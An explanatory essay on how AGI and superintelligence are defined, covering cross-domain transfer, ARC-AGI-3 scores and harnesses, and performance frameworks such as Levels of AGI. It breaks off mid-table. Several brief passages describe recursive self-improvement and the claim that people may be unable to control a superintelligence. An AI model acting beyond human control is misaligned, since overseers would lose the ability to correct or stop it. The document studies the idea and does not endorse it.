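# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: transfer, self-improvement, new knowledge and human control

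## What general intelligence and superintelligence mean in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far above human ability across virtually all domains. Both terms contrast with narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spam filter, which is competent only at one task or a few related tasks.

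These definitions compare a machine with people. Another common way to separate AGI from ASI is by what the machine does. On this account, AGI carries skills across domains without anyone tuning it for each task, while ASI improves itself and produces new knowledge on its own. People who use this distinction often add that humans can control AGI but may not be able to control ASI. It is an open question whether these properties separate AGI from ASI in this way, and whether they arrive together.

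### Breadth and level

"Intelligence" here covers two measurements, how many domains a system can handle and how well it handles them. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), the science journalist George Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Large language models are programs that developers train to predict text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived years ago. He and Peter Norvig made this argument in a 2023 essay, reasoning that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their conclusion follows if "general" refers only to breadth.

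Other researchers consider both breadth and performance. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework that grades systems on each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite the framework's label of "Virtuoso Narrow AI" for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which places it near the top of the scale for performance and at the bottom for breadth.

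Breadth is the harder of the two to define. The DeepMind framework divides it into only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, and propose five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. But counting tasks does not show whether a system can learn new ones. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. It distinguishes the ability to perform many predefined tasks from the capability to be trained for any task, a difference that matters a good deal for AGI. A thousand narrow programs bundled behind one menu could perform many tasks but could not learn another.

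Some people doubt that the dimension exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, 2024) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly.

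Level of intelligence is easier to define within a single domain. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses five grades: subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) and optimal. A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The "optimal" grade is included because in games like noughts and crosses, a human who plays correctly can always force a draw, and no amount of intelligence can do better.

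The Legg-Hutter score, named after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, combines breadth and level into one number. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler tasks. A chess engine scores badly because chess is only one of infinitely many tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the score as a loose guide, since nobody can compute it exactly. On a scale of this kind, intelligence is a continuum, and ASI is much further along it than AGI, but the scale itself doesn't mark a border between them.

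### Where the words came from

The idea of ASI is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thus defined the machine by its performance and inferred self-improvement from that definition.

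The term "AGI" came out of a search for a book title. In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a collection with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalls thinking this title too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had once worked for him, offered "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that he avoided the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who built existing systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also concedes that "general" is a flawed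 word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others.

The term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some of her colleagues thought too much effort was going into single tasks such as chess. They used "AGI" to signal a return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative, used to divide researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else.

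The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence, in two versions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and dealing with others. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects. For example, you cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

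AGI used to refer to the breadth of a system's abilities, and superintelligence to its level of ability across a broad range of tasks, but the two meanings now overlap. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work", which requires more than matching human performance. The table of terms in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) describes full AGI as working at or beyond expert level on roughly all human intellectual tasks, and lists "super-human" general-purpose AI as a related term. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who talk about AGI now mean what he would call ASI.

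The confusion affects judgments about whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. By Agüera y Arcas's test, it had arrived several years earlier. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark. Much of the dispute is over which property "AGI" refers to, and there may be little disagreement about what Astra can do.

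### How current systems learn and act

Claims about transfer and self-improvement are claims about particular parts of an AI system, so the parts need names.

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. This repeats over trillions of words. Predicting text well takes knowledge as well as grammar. For example, the model needs some geography to continue "the capital of Australia is" correctly. That is why Agüera y Arcas thinks next-word prediction is unlike other narrow tasks, and why a system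 trained on it can end up with broad abilities.

Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights through further training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

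A model can also pick up a task without any change to its weights. For example, an insurer might paste three claims into the prompt (the text a user gives the model), each with its correct category, followed by a fourth claim with no category. A capable model will usually follow the pattern and categorize the fourth claim. Researchers call this in-context learning. It lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt, so a new session needs them again.

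An agent is a model that acts in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to search the web or run code. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result as new text, and the model then produces the next instruction, until the job is finished. The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the model's inputs, manages its memory and gives it tools. A harness that saves notes to a file and loads them the next day gives an agent lasting memory even though the model's weights never change. The same weights can perform much better in one harness than in another, so it is a little unclear what a test of "the model" measures.

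"Tuning" can mean several kinds of work. The insurer could fine-tune the weights on ten thousand old claims, write a long and careful prompt, or pay an engineer to build a harness with a claims database in it. All three are task-specific tuning, which is work that somebody does for one task before the system attempts it. A good score after such work is weaker evidence of generality than the same score without it. "Self-improvement" can also mean different things. An agent might rewrite its own harness, which leaves its weights unchanged, or train a successor with better weights, which is a far bigger undertaking.

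### Four claims inside one distinction

The popular distinction between AGI and ASI bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Cross-domain transfer marks AGI. A system is general when it uses what it learned in one domain to perform, or to learn faster, in another, without task-specific tuning.
2. Self-improvement marks ASI. More exactly, recursive self-improvement does: AI contributes to the making of better AI, which then contributes more to the next round.
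3. Independent knowledge production marks ASI. The system produces results that are new and true, with little human choice, steering or checking.
4. Control changes between the two. People can check what an AGI does, correct it and stop it, and they lose some or all of that ability with an ASI.

All four claims have precedents in the literature, though seldom in quite this form. In Aguirre's table, narrow AI lacks transfer learning and full AGI has "efficient learning and knowledge transfer". The claim about self-improvement goes back to Good, and the one about new knowledge to Bostrom, whose list of fields includes scientific creativity. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala write in an Alignment Forum wiki entry that humanity probably could not control a superintelligence, because of its intelligence. Good's view was more conditional. He thought that people would have nothing left to invent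 after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could keep control of it.

Many researchers, however, define ASI by performance alone. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, count a system as ASI if it has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Their report lists recursive improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI, along with scaling up existing methods, a change of AI paradigm, and large collectives of interacting agents. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats recursive self-improvement as a way ASI could emerge. It defines ASI by abilities that surpass people's in virtually all domains, and adds that such a system could set its own goals.

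The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a developer reached superhuman performance in every field by scaling alone, with human engineers making all the design decisions. Genewein and colleagues would call the result ASI. Someone who defines ASI by self-improvement would have to say it isn't, or at least not yet. Good's reasoning reduces the disagreement somewhat, since a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at AI research, and so would be *able* to improve AI whether or not anyone let it. But that ability distinguishes ASI from less capable systems only if they lack it, and a performance definition doesn't guarantee that they do. The same reasoning applies to defining ASI by its ability to produce new knowledge.

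Performance definitions have problems too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims to have built AGI chooses the set and can widen or narrow it afterwards. The paper also gives the best practical defence of the approach, which is that if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid occupations, insisting on a further criterion of generality starts to look like metaphysics. That seems right, but it leaves open how wide the range has to be. Morris and her colleagues did not specify which tasks to use when they published their framework, or how many tasks separate a narrow system from a general one.

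"Levels of AGI" deliberately grades systems by what they can do, not how they do it. But its examples of what a general system must be able to do include "metacognitive tasks", such as learning new skills. Its performance-based definition therefore keeps a version of the transfer claim by treating the ability to learn as one of the tasks.

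## Transfer across domains without task-specific tuning

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of cross-domain transfer proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. A robot that had only memorised its owner's kitchen would fail, whereas a person can do it because cupboards and kettles work in much the same way everywhere and people know how to look for things.

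Transfer can be a criterion for AGI only if researchers can distinguish it from other reasons a system might do well at a new task.

### A simple measure

To measure how much learning task A helps a system with task B, researchers can divide the number of examples it needs to reach a fixed standard on B from scratch by the number it needs after learning A.

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a program needs 10,000 labelled recordings to learn to detect a failing water pump by its sound, but a copy that has already learned to identify birds by their song needs only 500. The ratio, 10,000 / 500 = 20, measures how much learning birdsong first helped. A ratio of 1 would mean that it made no difference. If the bird-trained copy needed 12,500 recordings, the ratio would be 0.8, meaning that the first task had made the second harder to learn, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder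 and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for the same limited capacity in a model or pull its weights in conflicting directions.

The ratio leaves out the data used to learn task A. If learning birdsong took five million recordings, and each later task saves 9,500, the program would have to learn 527 such tasks before it had saved more recordings than the early training used. Language models are in roughly this position, because they train once on an enormous amount of text and afterwards need few examples, or none, for each of many tasks. Much of the argument over AGI is about whether that text should count against them.

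A program can also score well on task B without transfer if its training data was broad enough to include B. If pump recordings were among the five million, the program needs no new examples and the ratio is infinite, even though nothing it learned from birds helped it with pumps.

There is some evidence of this with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are coloured-grid tests made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes a check it ran on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, Gemini still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. The foundation infers that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. It also explains that a developer could go further by having a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve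 them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A model trained this way would hardly need to adapt during the test.

Fine-tuning is easier to detect because its training examples can be counted. If a company fine-tunes a system on 10,000 pump recordings and publishes only the final accuracy, the result shows that the system can identify faulty pumps but provides no evidence of transfer.

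The ratio is worst at detecting help from a harness. If an engineer writes into the harness that a failing bearing whines at a rising pitch, the program needs fewer recordings and the ratio goes up, even though the knowledge came from the engineer.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet built these concerns into a definition. He defined the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are whatever the system has before it starts learning, whether evolution or a programmer put it there. Experience is the data and practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practised on. Leaving out most of the formal apparatus, the idea is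 a fraction:

efficiency = (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

High skill alone shows little, because a developer can achieve it by adding to the priors or experience in the denominator. A complete table of moves for noughts and crosses never loses, but it has learned nothing, since all of its skill is built in. A Go program can become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, which gives it a great deal of experience with positions much like those it will meet in a match. The fraction is low for both, and high for a child who plays an unfamiliar card game passably after watching two rounds.

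Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that AI scored below 20% until 2024. The winners of the first competition, in 2020, reached roughly that level with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, which means much of their program's skill came from its priors. The breakthrough came with models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Language models that skip this step still do poorly on the first version of the test, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper.

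### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The prompt for AI models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and adds only how to submit a move and what carries over to the next turn. Each game has several levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

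The designers tried to give people and machines the same priors. The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry, gravity and bouncing, and the ideas that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tested new games for novelty. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the 25 public ones.

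For the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Testers also tried about nine games per session, so most had a little practice at similar games before starting a new one.

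The score depends on how few actions the AI takes as well as whether it succeeds. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

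The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that finished only the first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%, so the models of March 2026 were mostly stuck at the beginning. Scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September results for Astra, one per harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives an intermediate score for Claude Opus 5.

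| Model | Setup | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 0.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 7.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 30.2% | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness (minimal) | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

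### What the harness contributes

ARC Prize originally said it would use no harness for official scores, arguing that a future AGI would not need special help with a new task. But some software always has to connect the model to the game, and ARC Prize now calls its own version the Standard harness. It gives every model the same bare interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

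OpenAI had argued for these features in July. Under ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work the game out again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Turning on both features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth.

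Whether using a harness counts as task-specific tuning depends on what the harness contains. Researchers at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 with access to a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such handcrafted strategies do not carry over to unseen games, and that scores obtained with them mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the strategies. For the same reason, the foundation ignores scores on the public games. It has released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying a human's moves, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system called Tycho that reached 100% in July for $2,986.

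The Provider Adapter, by contrast, holds no information about the games. A lawyer drafting contracts in Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, gets the same two features. So using the adapter doesn't make the 99.9% a tuned result. The adapter may even allow a fairer comparison with the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness is still better for comparing models with one another.

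Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that the Standard harness largely tests bookkeeping. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting from no reasoning to maximum. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, presumably because deciding what to write down is part of the skill. That is a reasonable requirement, but nobody has tested how well people play when they forget their reasoning after every move.

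The harness comparison doesn't settle other doubts about tuning. Even if the useful settings are general, OpenAI found them by studying failures on this benchmark. Training is a bigger worry. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns of "domain-specific overfitting", in which a developer trains a model on large numbers of synthetic lookalike games. Keeping the real games private stops a model from memorising them, but not from training on similar ones. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule it out.

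If Astra had become better at learning in general, it ought to have improved on a wide range of tasks. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same score as its predecessor. Astra made up far fewer facts, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. This is only weak evidence against a general gain, because a single index is a coarse measure and Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version with one that has harder tasks and more private test sets.

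### Why ARC Prize did not call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system met this definition, and it maintained that position in September. The games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and share one small format, whereas much of what people learn to do has none of these properties. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

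ARC Prize had expected that an AI might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than a person, and it admitted that Astra proved this wrong. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now thinks that frontier models either fail to understand a game or use about as few actions as people do. Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording for example that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

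Action efficiency covers only part of Chollet's denominator. It counts the experience a system gets inside the game but not what came before, which for a language model means an enormous quantity of text. It also leaves out computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

The games also do not directly measure the transfer ratio. Astra's notes last for only one game, so the test does not show whether learning the first game made the second one easier. It measures how well Astra's training prepared it for a small unfamiliar world. The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn such a world quickly, but much weaker evidence that what it learns in one job would help it with the next, which is a good part of what people want from a general system.

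### Has AGI already arrived?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 claim on the breadth that models gain from learning to predict text. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task for this reason. Human brains work differently, since people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning as cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

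This argument is limited evidence of transfer because a task nobody trained a model to do may still be close to things in its training text. Nobody trained the models of 2023 to write sonnets about tax law, but their training text included plenty of both. Combining the two is a kind of transfer, with low generalization difficulty. Models of that kind did badly where the difficulty was higher, as in the first ARC-AGI test. So they had breadth but little of the efficiency that Chollet was asking for.

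More recently, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks claimed in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, 2026). Goldfeder and colleagues, who count this among the claims that AGI is already here, object that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They cite Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to cope with a place it has never seen.

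OpenAI's claim about Astra was more hedged than much of the coverage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*, a contributor article in Entrepreneur, contends that OpenAI never made that claim, though Brockman's remark comes close.

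The most widely shared comparison after the launch was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also published it, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for one generation of models.

Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher now at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, would not be satisfied by either figure. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet. Such a system, he said, would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. By this standard, the five million bird recordings in the pump example would count as part of the data the system needed.

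His standard is too strict for a test of human-level intelligence, since people would fail it too. A milder version would require only that a system learn as much from as little as people do, counting everything it has read. Current language models fail that version because they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their defenders can reply that people start with priors that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, and that pretraining partly substitutes for those priors. Chollet's definition allows for this by including both priors and experience in the denominator. But nobody knows how to measure what evolution supplied in the same units as a text corpus, so the definition cannot yet settle whether language models learn as efficiently as people.

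Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor cited in the Entrepreneur piece, calls present systems "jagged AGI" because they are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. His criticism bears more directly on transfer than Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark, which mainly concerns new knowledge. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains the jaggedness by arguing that reasoning models can automate a domain if their training covered the relevant knowledge and answers can be checked exactly, as in programming, but struggle elsewhere. It argues that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way.

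If that is correct, these systems acquire skills one domain at a time, at considerable expense, and only appear general. The foundation wrote this before Astra, whose success with unfamiliar games counts against the strongest form of the claim. A weaker form is consistent with that success, because the games offer an exact check on whether a level has been completed. As of autumn 2026, there is good evidence that the best models can learn new tasks quickly when the tasks are small and success is unmistakable. The evidence that they can do so in open-ended work is much weaker, and AGI by the transfer criterion requires quick learning in both kinds of task.

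### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the search for AGI starts by mistakenly treating human intelligence as general. In their view, evolution made people very good at a limited set of things that mattered for survival, and people don't notice how limited the set is because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is chess, where programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best player ever. The researchers conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen is good only compared with other humans.

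Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, and the Legg-Hutter score averages performance across those environments. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about people, that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this respect, the brain resembles a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

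Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they doubt is obvious, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument seems stronger than Hassabis's, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory and time could also compute anything computable. Generality in his sense would therefore not distinguish a brain from a laptop.

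The chess example is less convincing. It shows that people play chess poorly compared with machines, which is little evidence of how many kinds of things they can learn. People learn chess, calculus and how to land an airliner, although evolution never selected them for any of these. Most people mean this kind of transfer when they call human intelligence general.

Much of the case against generality also relies on a mathematical result, the "No Free Lunch" theorem. It shows, roughly, that no learning method beats every other across all possible problems, because a method that gains on some must lose on others. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody will need to solve them. The theorem leaves open whether one system could be very good at real-world problems, which share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks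 share structure, but they argue that a specialist will still usually do better. AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures because its designers focused entirely on proteins. A system that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting them, unless it contained a protein specialist.

In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They point out that this gives researchers something definite to measure, whereas a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing list of tasks. They say SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, but it drops the word "general" and his insistence on human intelligence as the benchmark.

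Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that language models will get there. A model that predicts one token at a time can go wrong at each step. In a lecture they cite, LeCun gives the chance of a fully correct output as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error per step and n is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and 500 steps, the chance is about 0.7%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one, but an agent that sees the result of each action can notice a mistake and correct it. Judging by the notes that ARC Prize published, GPT-6 Astra, apparently a language model given its name, was still accurately tracking positions and mechanisms hundreds of frames into a game. However, Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that fast adaptation benefits from a world model, an internal representation of how an environment behaves that a system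 can use to plan. Astra's shorthand looks a lot like one, although Astra wrote it out in text and they recommend learning it in a more abstract form.

Replacing generality with speed still leaves the question of breadth. A system that could master any board game in ten minutes but learn nothing else would be very fast, but nobody would call it SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have to specify a range of tasks as well, and they choose those with "utility", a term they leave for others to define. Their proposal also requires adaptability, the supposed mark of AGI, to lead to superhuman performance, although the popular distinction keeps the two apart. They want to stop using human performance as the yardstick, yet SAI still has to exceed humans at whatever humans can do. They do not specify whether, at chess, that means beating an ordinary player or Carlsen.

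## Which humans the two levels are measured against

A program that beats the median adult at chess may still lose to any club player, and one that beats every club player may lose to Magnus Carlsen. Large companies can also do some things that no individual can, such as design an airliner, so a machine could be better at aircraft design than any living person and still be worse at it than Boeing.

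Defining AGI and ASI by performance requires choosing which humans to compare each with. Under such a definition, the two differ only in how well they perform across a broad range of tasks, regardless of what process produced the ability.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, defend this view as part of their Levels of AGI framework. Like Alan Turing, they separate the question of whether a machine can think from what it can do, and they consider the latter easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. They also point out that language models succeed without learning the way people do, so a brain-like process can't be a requirement. They judge systems by potential, so a system that could do an accountant's job counts as able to do it even if the law reserves the job for people. Their definition of ASI doesn't include recursive self-improvement, which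 the paper mentions only in a list of dangers that some people associate with AGI.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

The framework has six levels, from 0 (no AI) to 5. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
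| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | None yet (this would be ASI) |

*Defining AI Agents* calls level 4 "Exceptional", but the percentile is the same.

A general system's level is the standard it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and her colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI because they were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

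Morris and colleagues also use the levels to sort rival definitions of AGI. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at level 1, many older ones at level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter at level 4.

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question. For writing in English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar much higher than it sounds. Most adults can't prepare a corporate tax return, and the median person with that skill probably does it for a living. Under a strict reading, a Competent AGI would have to match the typical practitioner in most cognitive fields, which no human can do.

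Morris and her colleagues don't always apply their own rule strictly. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw well.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes comparing AI with a different group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and machines would get the same instructions and tools. The tests would cover ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the result for each would be the percentage of people the system outperforms. According to the paper, a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample.

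That comparison understates the breadth of a system that is slightly better than average at all ten faculties, because few people are above the median on every one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but it would still be only about one in 11 if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed.

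Burnell and colleagues profile hypothetical systems because they don't think existing tests are good enough to profile real ones. Many of the tests are public, and they leave large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real systems against a well-educated adult. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed such a person's "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that gets all 100 counts as an AGI.

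| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
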